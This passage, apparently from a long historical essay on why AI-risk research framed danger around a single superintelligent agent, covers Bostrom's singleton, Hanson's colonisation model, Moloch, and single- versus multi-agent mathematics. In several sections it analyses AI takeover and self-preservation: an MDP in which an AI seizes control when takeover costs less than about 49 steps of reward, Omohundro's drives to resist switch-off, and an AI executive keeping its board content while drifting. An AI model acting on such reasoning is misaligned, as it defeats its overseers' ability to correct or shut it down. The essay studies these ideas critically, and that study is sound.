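Several leading AI companies are close to one another today, and training a new flagship model takes months. If each six-month training run doubled capability, a company with a three-month lead would have an AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. This is only an illustration, and it could be far off for an AI that does its own research or learns new skills without a full training run. People who believe in a sudden jump would also expect a close race before it, so today's close race is weak evidence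 against their view.

### Does the framing rise and fall with the belief?

Belief in a fast takeoff came before the single-agent framing, as it must have if it produced that framing. Good's version is decades older than the field of AI risk. But his idea was available to everyone, and Moravec, Kurzweil and Hanson all expected astonishingly fast change without settling on a lone superintelligence. Yudkowsky differed from them in expecting the growth to happen in one place. So the belief in a local takeoff is the only part of this explanation that can account for why people chose this picture over its rivals.

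The argument itself persuaded some people, by their own account. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that *Superintelligence* first drew him into the area and that he initially found its arguments quite convincing. He said he had read the usual objections, but that critics mostly gave general reasons for doubt and seldom identified a faulty step.

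When Garfinkel later examined the steps himself, he found that proponents had hardly argued for one of them. They had written a good deal about how a machine with human-like abilities might quickly become far more intelligent, but they tended to assume that the first such machine would arrive suddenly, in a world that AI had not yet changed much. He called this the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. If he is right, the argument about self-improvement persuaded readers, and they accepted the assumption of an isolated machine along with it. Persuasion would then be a less complete explanation of why the picture became standard than it first appears.

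Garfinkel thought it more plausible that AI systems would take over more tasks each year. The first system able to do everything a person can would then appear among many others, some of them already far better than people at particular jobs. He applied this to AI research as well. Making better computer chips, for example, involves many different tasks, and AI might automate them one at a time, with no single year in which automated science arrives.

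Lempel and colleagues asked Garfinkel whether a runaway could instead begin once one AI contributed more to AI progress than all the others combined. He agreed that such an AI might extend its lead, but said that some big jump must already have happened for it to be so far ahead. He put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, though he called that number somewhat made up. To give a sense of scale, he mentioned Paul Christiano's view that the economy was very unlikely to jump suddenly from its usual growth of about 3% a year to 50% or more.

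Garfinkel said that a better argument from human evolution could change his mind. Few generations separate humans from ancestors who could make only crude tools, and if AI development followed a similar course, most of the progress might come in the last year or even the last month. Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in 2008, though he thought it only lightly suggested a threshold. Neither could say which changes in the brain caused the jump in ability, so it is hard to know whether AI developers should expect a similar one.

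If the explanation is right, the framing should also have weakened as people gave up on a sudden jump, and something like this happened. In 2019 Adamczewski concluded that *Superintelligence* relies on a jump at several points. Without one, it is hard to see how a single system gains a decisive strategic advantage, or why people couldn't learn to control AI by trial and error. He found that newer arguments often left out the jump, and that some also left out the alignment problem and dealt with misuse, war or competition that erodes human values. A year later, the specialists surveyed by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett rated the lone superintelligence scenario level with competing ones.

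This fits, but people may not have changed their minds. One reader of Adamczewski suggested that the field had simply let in people who had always worried about other things, such as misuse. But most of the survey's respondents remembered lowering their own probability for that scenario, so at least some people did change their minds. The scenario combined a quick rise with a single winner, and we can't tell which of the two they had come to doubt. Others kept working on a sudden jump while thinking it unlikely, because they wanted to be prepared for it.

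Adamczewski reported that Christiano and Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still saw misalignment as the source of the danger. In their account, misaligned AIs spread through the economy and human values gradually lose influence. The danger depends on how far AIs are ahead of people, and the best AI needn't be far ahead of the second best. Yudkowsky had allowed for a version of this in 2008, when he warned that many AIs might develop at a similar pace, trade with each other, and reach a compromise that left humans out.

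Both versions contain many AIs, yet the paper counts show that most technical researchers went on studying one model at a time rather than how AIs bargain, compete and combine. A fast takeoff gives a reason to study the one machine that wins, but it can't explain why people who expected gradual progress, with many AIs at once, also worked mainly on single systems.

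## Bostrom's singleton and the case against competition

A fast takeoff would give one party the chance to dominate the world, and some influential writers on AI risk came to think that outcome was desirable. They feared that many powerful agents, competing with no authority above them, would eventually destroy almost everything people value, however slowly the technology arrived. Bostrom's term "singleton" gave them a name for the alternative, a single authority above all other agents. If this fear helped to produce the single-agent framing, the idea of a single authority must at some point have become the idea of a single machine, and Bostrom's own texts are the place to look for that change.

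### From one agency to one machine

In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. Bostrom had borrowed the word for world orders by 22 November 1998, when he sent a message headed *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (Bostrom, 1998) to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. He was still looking for a really good definition, but he began by saying that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind". A singleton might have one mind or contain many independent ones. He associated it with global efficiency but left open what the efficiency was for, which might simply be to let humans and posthumans live as they liked without coercion.

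In the texts that followed, a machine was one of several possible singletons. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, listed a worldwide democracy, a global dictatorship, a lasting alliance of the strongest states, a kindly superintelligence too powerful to resist, and a self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, formally defined the term as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world republic could qualify, unless there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

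The oddest of these is the moral code, which might require people to give preferential treatment to others who follow it. Once enough people follow it and can detect cheats, everyone else has a selfish reason to join, and the code could eventually coordinate the whole world with nobody in charge. Bostrom also counted a world whose inhabitants all came to share the same basic values, and said that together they would form an "agency" in the broad sense he intended.

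In the same note, Bostrom stated the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this more likely true than not. Much of his evidence came from political history, in which bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He expected better surveillance and reliable lie detection to support this trend, and cryptography to work against some kinds of singleton. He also mentioned that a single agency might get a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology and use it to stop others from catching up.

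Bostrom kept the broad definition in *Superintelligence*. In chapter 5, a singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, a strong set of global norms or an alien overlord, so long as it can solve all major global coordination problems. The contenders to form one are at first mostly "projects", meaning teams of people building a machine, but Bostrom then considers a frontrunner that is itself an AI system. Its parts would have no private interests, so it could grow and keep secrets without the trouble that human organisations have with disloyal staff.

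Bostrom also asked whether a winner would use its lead. When the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, it proposed international control of atomic energy, in the Baruch Plan, instead of trying to conquer other countries. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells this example and reports Bostrom's view that many of the restraints on human powers would not apply to an artificial system. One such restraint is people's reluctance to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

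The key passage is Bostrom's argument that the default outcome may be catastrophe. He says that "the initial superintelligence" might obtain a decisive strategic advantage and would then be "in a position to form a singleton". If it did, the future would depend on the goals of one machine, and Bostrom's next premise is that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. World republics and moral codes also satisfy the definition of a singleton, but they play no part in this argument.

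So "one agency" became "one machine" in 2014 because the winner changed, but Bostrom had not redefined the word "singleton". According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of the book's next chapter, he used "wise singleton" for any patient, internally coordinated actor without opponents, and thought that human intelligence would already be enough for such an actor to take over much of the accessible universe. Some later readers did narrow the concept. Pablo (2022), in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, said that humanity could be a singleton without a world government but must behave "roughly like a coherent agent", which is closer to the idea of one mind than the 1998 message was.

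### A race to the stars

In his 1998 message, Bostrom gave one example of a world without a singleton, which he took from Hanson. Hanson had announced a paper called *Burning the Cosmic Commons* to the same mailing list in March (Hanson, 1998). He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, not to argue for central authority. He thought we could learn more about how a civilisation would spread from economics than from astronomers' intuitions.

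The model is in the July 1998 version of *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, in which Hanson thanks Bostrom for comments. "Seeds" fly to "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. Colonies want different things and are free to pursue them. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier will be descendants of those who moved fastest, whatever the founders intended.

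Suppose a colony has resources R to spend on seeds, each seed costs C, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. At the frontier, where nearly every oasis is empty, the colony will found G = R/(C × A) new ones on average. A lineage with G below 1 dies out. In a lineage with G above 1, some members can trade a little growth for extra speed and pull ahead of the rest, so competition pushes G down to exactly 1. A colony might launch a trillion seeds, but on average only one would found another colony.

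Colonists in this race will put great effort into making their seeds tougher. In Hanson's example, a trillion plain seeds are worth no more than a million that penetrate twice as well, or a thousand that penetrate twice as well again. (If the same share of seeds fails on each stretch of the journey, doubling their toughness is like halving the distance, so the number needed falls to its square root.) This effort only makes the colonists faster. Hanson also expected them to leave many resources unused, because anyone who stays behind for a slow project falls out of the race.

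Wei Dai, another member of the list, asked whether colonists could enforce property rights on one another. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that the colonists in his model already move at the fastest sustainable speed, so property rights could only slow them down. Anyone who cheated would then get ahead of the police, and the resources needed to catch a cheat grow roughly exponentially with the cheat's lead. Property rights would probably have to bind the colonists before they left. Hanson (2008) later said in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era".

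Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with a model in which settlers travel very long distances at once. Settlement then takes few generations, so the pressure to waste everything on speed might never build up. A wave crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide would go through about 1,000 generations with hops of 100 light years, but only one if a single hop covered the whole distance. Hanson's result is therefore a good deal less certain than its later uses suggest.

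### Evolution without anyone worth having

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom applied a similar argument to the whole economy, starting from Hanson's 1994 article, in which uploads copy themselves and wages fall. Colonising space would not stop incomes from falling, because even settlers spreading at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, while the number of uploads could grow exponentially. With everyone near subsistence, small differences in efficiency would decide who survived.

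An upload in this position might stop doing its own arithmetic and rent a module that does it better, then outsource its language and finally its decisions about its own life. Uploads that insisted on doing everything themselves would be like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and competitors would gradually displace them. The result might be a rich and technologically brilliant society made of modules, in which nobody was conscious. In a milder version, the workers are still conscious but have time only for drudgery. Moravec, whose books Bostrom cited, had imagined minds exchanging their parts in much the same way and was fairly untroubled by it, but Bostrom thought it might destroy everything that gives the future value.

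Bostrom considered two remedies. One was to stop ruthless competitors from arising, which he thought hopeless because some people alive now would make the necessary sacrifices. The other was to change which traits succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy themselves. But a country that did this on its own would fall behind countries that didn't, so selection would then act on countries. He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution.

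The conclusion is conditional. Bostrom said he didn't know whether evolution would lead this way by default, and that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent oppressive regime. In the 2005 note, he listed other problems a singleton could solve, including arms races and a single state or group using a breakthrough to harm everyone else. But he also pointed out that a bad singleton would lack the checks that rivalry places on states. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others can overtake it, its citizens can emigrate, and reformers can point to somewhere better.

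### "Singletons Rule OK"

Yudkowsky took up this case in *Singletons Rule OK*, a post of 30 November 2008 that directly follows Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* in the collected debate. He described a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local entity the option of becoming "one kind of Bostromian singleton". He recognized that the concept was broad enough to also include a federated world government with its own military, or a galactic operating system whose master account answered to an 80% vote.

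He found a future without any singleton "obviously abhorrent". Agents able to attack one another would devote huge resources to defence, and colonists would squander the shared resources of space. He also had a fear that didn't depend on selection, which was that a single sadist with a private star system could run and torture a vast number of captive minds, perhaps without anyone outside ever knowing. Preventing this requires a guarantee that holds everywhere, which is harder to meet than making most of the future go well.

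Yudkowsky also said that if he turned out to be wrong about fast self-improvement, he would still aim for a singleton, by having uploads set up a constitutional operating system under majority control. At least in his case, then, the wish for a single authority did not depend on the belief that one machine would win.

Several readers thought a singleton would be worse than the competition it was meant to end. A commenter named Chris said that absolute power terrified him no matter who held it. If a group held it, its members would fight for control, and a democracy could still rush into disaster. Someone would also have to write the first constitution, and Chris saw no reason to expect that person to turn down the chance to be king. He preferred competing powers, even with many casualties, to a tyranny with no prospect of ending.

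Yudkowsky answered that Lord Acton's warning about power applies to humans, and that a well-designed AI need not share their tendency to become corrupt. He admitted that designing such an AI, and trusting the people who set it up, would not be simple. This only partly answers Chris, who worried about the founders as well as the finished AI.

Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the sort, but he again worried that trying to create one could lead to total war. He argued that an AI project that announced a plan to take over the world could start a serious conflict for nothing if no AI could take over easily. Carl Shulman argued in favor of a singleton that it can dissolve itself if people change their minds about what is good, while nobody can recall a wave of colonists.

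Another exchange exposed a weakness in the concept. Russell, a commenter, suggested that a hundred neighbours could point giant lasers at the sadist's star system and demand that he stop. Shulman replied that a shared moral code that includes provisions for its own defence is one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. Russell answered that in that case we already live in one and nobody will object to keeping it. He was probably exaggerating, since no present code can prevent every threat to its own supremacy. But the two sides disagree much less if a hundred cooperating neighbours count as a singleton than if the word means a machine.

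### Moloch and the Gardener

The popular form of the argument is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander uses Moloch, a god of child sacrifice in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as a name for competition that nobody controls. In one of his examples, rats live comfortably on an island and make art until there are as many of them as the food supply can support. Some give up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of them starve. After enough generations no rat makes art, and the survivors are no better fed than before.

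Alexander found the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops, campaign finance and about ten other cases. He thought four things had kept it in check so far: spare resources, physical limits such as the need for sleep, the need for firms and politicians to please people, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken the first three and thought coordination would not be strong enough to make up for it. A well-run country could isolate itself for a while, but its neighbours would eventually outcompete or conquer it.

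He thought the future would by default end in either Yudkowsky's superintelligence with some random goal or Hanson's economy of emulated people. To avoid both, he wanted to install "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He got the idea that this was achievable from Bostrom's book, which argued that self-improvement might put one entity far enough ahead to suppress all competition permanently.

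In this essay Hanson's world of many minds, once an alternative to the lone superintelligence, becomes one of the reasons for building one. Readers could now agree that many minds were likely by default and still conclude that everything depended on getting a single machine right.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher sympathetic to much of Yudkowsky's outlook, identifies the Gardener with Bostrom's singleton in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Alexander wrote that central control risks producing a Stalin and that its absence leaves everyone in traps, and Carlsmith says Alexander seems willing by the end to "risk Stalin". Carlsmith asks how much coordination to expect from minds smarter than ours, and how badly goodness really does in competition. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that the traps depend on people being 100% selfish, and that the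 result would change if they were only 95% selfish. That objection may work for fishermen sharing a lake, but it works less well against Bostrom's version, which needs only a ruthless minority that can multiply faster than everyone else.

### A new name for an older idea

Bostrom's word "singleton" seems not to have created the framing, since futurists were already discussing the possibility it named. In 1986 Drexler described a leading force that might end up alone, and by 1996 Yudkowsky was writing about runaway self-improvement. In the heading of Bostrom's 1998 message, "singleton" already appeared beside "SI", the list's shorthand for superintelligence. Bostrom used the word for a broader possibility than most other futurists were describing.

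The case against competition may have had more influence than the word "singleton". Bostrom reported in 1998 that Yudkowsky thought whatever came after the singularity could take care of itself, so Yudkowsky did not seem to fear an ungoverned future then. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* described a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. By 2008 he was defending singletons with Hanson's idea of the cosmic commons. This sequence is consistent with Hanson and Bostrom having influenced him, but it doesn't prove that they did. The idea of a runaway machine also predates the case against competition.

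The argument did not persuade everyone who understood it. Hanson built the colonisation model and still preferred competition. In the comments on Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group, one reader recalled that Bostrom had originally wanted a singleton in order to stop evolutionary selection, and suggested that it might need no other power. Paul Christiano replied that he disagreed completely with this view of evolution and wasn't sure what such a limited singleton would mean. He later wrote some of the best-known accounts of AI risk without a single winner. If the argument mattered, one would expect people who rejected it to be less drawn to the single-winner picture. Hanson and Christiano fit that pattern, but two people are a very small sample.

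Fear of competition could also have led researchers away from the single agent, because anyone who thinks that rivalry among many agents will ruin the future has an excellent reason to study that rivalry. *Moloch*, a post by a member of the Future of Humanity Institute, said that the institute might do some research on Alexander's idea. The fear leads to work on one machine only if people also believe that a machine can end the competition and that nothing else can do it in time. It therefore seems to have strengthened the single-agent framing among people who already expected a decisive lead, but to have had little effect on its own.

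### Why the institutions went missing

Bostrom's definition should have attracted people who study treaties, federations and international law. He had also given them a reason to start early, since a singleton set up before a breakthrough could share the benefits more fairly than one the winner imposed afterwards. *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) is one example of such work. It derived policy goals such as a fair allocation of the benefits and a good decision-making process. But it came six years after *Superintelligence*, and in the meantime the field had put much more effort into the goals of machines than into how a world republic should be set up.

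Speed is one likely reason. Nations take years to negotiate a treaty, and a takeoff of days or weeks would leave them no time. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, still argues that an agent with a decisive edge can make formal checks and balances "practically irrelevant". Anyone who accepts this can agree that a world republic could be a singleton, but won't expect one to form first.

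Bostrom's definition was also of little use to researchers who study institutions. It groups together a democracy, a dictator, a machine and a moral code because each can solve global coordination problems. It assumes that an institution can do this without explaining how, which is the hard part.

In a 2007 talk, transcribed by a participant in Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested a more institutional approach, a constitution for a large population of humans and AIs. He argued that people probably could not monitor machines that think faster than they do, but the machines could monitor one another, and each would have an interest in stopping lawbreakers. Omohundro said that the thinking had only just begun and asked economists, psychologists and sociologists for help. His proposal resembles the police clauses of Moravec's corporations. If it worked everywhere,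 it would also be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, though hardly anyone would have called it that.

In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Bostrom called keeping order across a galaxy "at root a technical problem" for a singleton. The singleton could give every colonist it sent out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and require them to pass that desire on to any successors they made. This would avoid Hanson's difficulty about catching cheats, because nobody would want to cheat. But it replaces the question of how to govern many agents with the question of how to design each agent's goals.

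## The mathematics of one agent and of many

Technical researchers, including those who expect gradual progress and many AIs, often turn a question about many agents into a question about the design of one, as Bostrom did in his footnote about galactic order. One proposed explanation is that they had good mathematics for a single agent but not for several, so they chose the problem their tools could handle. If so, we would expect researchers with other training to have chosen differently, and some authors to admit that they left out the other agents because including them was too hard.

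### One agent

The basic tool is expected utility. An agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few rules of consistency behaves like such an agent. One of the rules is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Many writers on AI risk concluded that a very capable machine would remove its inconsistencies and become a unitary agent.

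A Markov decision process, or MDP, extends this idea to a series of choices. It has five parts:

- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions the agent can take;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

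A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The value V of a state, meaning the most the agent can expect to earn from there, satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)].

The agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. With finitely many states and actions, exactly one V satisfies the equation, and at least one policy achieves it from every state. A computer can find V by starting with any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

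Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses a Markov decision process to work out when an AI would seize control from people. The AI earns a reward r at every step, and at each step people switch it off permanently with probability p. It can also take over, which always succeeds, reduces its total reward by C once, and removes the risk of being switched off. With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the expected discounted reward is r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), or about 50r, if the AI obeys, and γr/(1 − γ) − C, or 99r − C, if it takes over immediately. The AI therefore takes over if C is less than about 49r, the reward from 49 steps.

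The calculation is short because the people in it make no decisions. They appear only as the number p, which stays at 1% whether the AI is helpful or visibly preparing an attack. If they would never switch off an AI they trusted, then for a trusted AI p would be zero, obedience would be worth 100r, and the AI would gain nothing from takeover even if the attempt lost it no reward. Trust could sustain itself this way, and so could suspicion, but we can't predict which from an MDP that takes p as given.

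### Several agents

A Markov game has the same ingredients as an MDP, except that each agent has its own actions and its own reward function. The next state and everybody's rewards depend on what all the agents do together. If the others keep their policies fixed, an agent can average over their behaviour and treat them as part of the environment, which gives it an ordinary MDP to solve. But the others can solve their own MDPs in the same way, and when one agent changes its policy, it changes the MDP that each of the others faces.

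Each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others, so game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Many games have several equilibria, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided the players may choose at random.

An agent choosing alone between a payoff of 4 and a payoff of 3 takes the 4. In the game known as the stag hunt, two hunters face nearly the same choice. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3, but catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each. These are the payoffs to one hunter:

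| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching to hare. If both hunt hare, neither gains by going after a stag alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. But if a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4q on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag pays only if q is above 3/4. (In a third equilibrium each hunts stag with probability exactly 3/4, but the slightest change in expectations tips it towards one of the other two.)

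Greater intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty. A hunter who never makes a mistake in arithmetic still needs a value for q, the probability that the other hunter will turn up, and q depends on what the other hunter expects. The problem is worse in larger groups. If catching a stag takes eleven hunters who decide independently, each must be about 97% likely to turn up before the hunt is worth joining. Real hunters coordinate by talking, making promises or following custom, which the payoff table leaves out. Predicting what two superintelligences would do requires adding something similar to the model, but a researcher studying only one can leave it out.

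### Hard to solve and hard to define

Computer scientists have worked out how hard these problems are in the worst case. Saklakov cites results by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis from the 1980s on single agents and on decentralised control, in which several decision-makers act on different information. Others have since extended these results. In the table, a method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

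| Problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete: fast methods exist, though they are probably hard to split among many processors |
| One agent that sees part of the state, over a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete: probably no fast general method |
| Finding any equilibrium of a two-player game | PPAD-complete: probably no fast general method |
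| Finding the two-player equilibrium with the highest total payoff | NP-hard: probably no fast general method |
| A team with one shared goal whose members see different things, over a limited number of steps | NEXP-complete: certainly no fast general method |

The last row is striking because the team members have no conflict of interest. Their only difficulty is that they must act on different information and cannot share it freely.

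The table supports the explanation less well than it first appears to. A single agent faces a very hard problem once part of the world is hidden from it, as it is for every real machine. Some games are also fairly easy. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, can be solved quickly if the players move once and at the same time. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same expected payoff, so it doesn't matter much which one the players reach. AI's best-known successes at games, in chess, Go and two-player poker, were all in two-player zero-sum games.

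One large advantage of studying a single agent is that everyone agrees on what would count as a solution, even if nobody can compute it. In the stag hunt, by contrast, both pure equilibria are easy to find, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one the hunters will reach. If tractability drew researchers to the single agent, it was probably because they could define perfect behaviour, even though they often couldn't calculate it.

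### Perfect agents

The clearest example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and rules out those that contradict what it has seen. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer could run it, but it gave theorists an exact standard for how an extremely intelligent agent would behave.

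AIXI, the best-known definition of a perfect agent, considers only environments that a program could produce, and it models other agents as parts of those programs. No program can reproduce AIXI, so AIXI can't model another AIXI. The definition therefore fails in a world that contains two of them.

Steve Omohundro used similar tools to reach practical conclusions in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that an AI with almost any goal would want to improve itself, protect itself, keep its goals from changing and acquire resources. A machine built only to win at chess can't win after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. The argument requires only one agent with one utility function, and people appear in it mainly as obstacles. Omohundro also considered many agents and proposed a constitution for humans and AIs, but he had a worked-out argument only for a single agent.

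Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein continued in this style in MIRI's 2014 technical agenda. They asked how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of, how it could trust a smarter successor, and how to build an agent that accepts correction. Most of these questions are about designing one machine.

The mathematics arrived too late to have suggested the idea of a single winner. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates to the 2000s the turn from speculation to decision theory and Bayesian probability, and connects it with a wider trend in AI research. Drexler's leading force and Yudkowsky's first writing on runaway self-improvement came earlier. But expected utility gave a precise form to the idea of one mind with one set of goals.

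### Starting with one human and one machine

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger sorted the problems by how many humans and AI systems they involve. In what they call single/single delegation, one human hands a task to one AI system. The other cases are single/multi (one human, several AIs), multi/single (several humans, one AI) and multi/multi (several of each). A company or government counts as a single human if it is united enough for an AI to treat it as one.

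They called the single/single case, with one human and one AI, tempting and "perhaps conceptually simpler", but noted that making an AI do what even one person wants is still difficult. They suggested that this may be why most technical research on catastrophic risk had kept to that case. Their guess about their colleagues combines two motives. A researcher might study the case because it is easy to write down, or because it is a hard problem that must be solved before anything else will work.

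Critch and Krueger accepted the second motive. If nobody can get one machine to serve one person (the single/single case), arrangements among many people and many machines (the multi/multi case) are unlikely to go well. They also expected discoveries about the simplest case to help with the others. But they worried about what happens after a success. Outsiders will want a share of a powerful AI that obeys its owner. Its creators may disagree about what to do with it, or sell copies, and rival laboratories will try to build their own. Soon after somebody first solved the single/single case, the multi/multi case would arrive, perhaps before anybody had studied it. So a breakthrough that helps other researchers can still do harm if companies deploy it too early.

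Critch and Krueger gave both encouraging and worrying examples. In 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But in May 2010, trading algorithms with competing owners contributed to the stock market "flash crash". Critch and Krueger did not try to predict which example would be the better guide, and recommended preparing for the worse one. Even so, only four of their 29 research directions appear in the multi/multi chapter, though this undercounts the relevant work because they listed each direction under the simplest case to which it applied.

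Later the same year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch again called the single/single case a good first step, and said that many alignment researchers, himself included, saw it as a stepping stone. But he pointed out that AI researchers had long treated capabilities the same way, as a stepping stone to safe and useful products, and had started thinking about safety late.

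Christiano asked in the comments what extra technical research the later cases needed. He wrote that people could use the same methods to make an AI serve a firm or a government, and that AIs representing individuals could trade in markets and take part in democracies. He favoured improving those institutions but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful and loyal assistant doesn't automatically make society more stable. He wanted AI systems that fit into society, which meant that people other than the owner could see what a system was doing and whether it was fair.

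Critch and Christiano resumed the argument in 2021, in the comments under Critch's stories of catastrophe among competing automated companies. Critch imagined a company board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check that it still does what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage without the meetings. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop. Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. He argued that an aligned AI would explain the danger and help look for a way out.

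Christiano also thought that competition would erode human values very slowly. He gave the example of a party that saves 95% of its income while the average party saves 99%, and estimated that its share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.) Critch was more worried about the early period, when a small advantage might push one company or country after another into giving up control.

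Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made the most direct argument for delegation. She argued that once people have AIs that do what their users want, they can ask those AIs to design better ways to cooperate. She added that even uncooperative AIs would have an incentive to rebuild themselves as cooperative ones if they saw a small chance that their peers would do the same.

That last step depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt above, a small chance isn't nearly enough, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Kosoy's argument works better if an AI can cooperate on condition that the others do, and loses little when they don't. The argument also requires people to hand the problem over to AIs in time. In Critch's story, the boards already have capable AIs but have told them to hurry.

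Critch also objected that alignment comes in degrees. If something works with probability 0.9999 but has to work a million times in a row, the chance of success is practically zero. This calculation is a good reason not to round 0.9999 up to 1, but it is too gloomy as a forecast because it assumes that the failures are independent and that nobody can repair any of them.

Belief in a fast takeoff does not explain why people who expected many AIs also studied them one at a time, but Christiano's position helps explain it. In another online discussion, he said he thought a single superintelligence unlikely and expected a world full of superintelligent systems. He thought this made little difference to the importance of alignment research, because people will want each system to do what they intend however many there are. The main change, in his view, was that an aligned AI would have to stay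 competitive with unaligned ones. A participant objected that if no AI gains a decisive advantage, people can build many prototypes and weed out the bad ones, so getting the first design right matters less. Christiano's reasons may be wrong, but they are about priorities, and he could have held them even if the mathematics of many agents had been easy.

### "Singleton framing" in machine learning

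Most people who build AI systems may never have thought of modelling a single agent as a choice. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that machine learning rests on three assumptions that researchers rarely state. Exogeneity means that the process producing the data doesn't react to the system. Stationarity means that the world in which the system is used matches the one it trained on. Under the third assumption, which they call "singleton framing", researchers conceive of the system as a single optimiser acting on the world and treat other agents, if they model them at all, as things to predict. Unlike Bostrom's "singleton", this term describes how researchers set up a problem and leaves open who ends up in charge.

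They illustrate the harm with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco. Three competing AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the false demand. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people go without dinner, although every system has done its own task well. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change it.

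They argue that even a better system might not predict the reactions, because a new system at large scale creates situations with no precedent in the data, and people who know about a prediction can respond to it. The number of possible combinations of behaviour also grows rapidly as agents are added. Trivedi and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. This makes the problem tractable, but only until those agents adapt.

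This strongly supports the explanation because it names a specific simplification and why researchers make it. But the paper argues for a different research programme and doesn't count how often researchers simplify this way. The simplification is also sometimes harmless. A system that sorts X-rays by the bone they show, for example, can safely assume that bones won't react. Researchers make the same simplification throughout machine learning, mostly in work unrelated to takeover, so it can explain why safety researchers study one model at a time, but not why anyone expected one model to win.

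### Other tools were available

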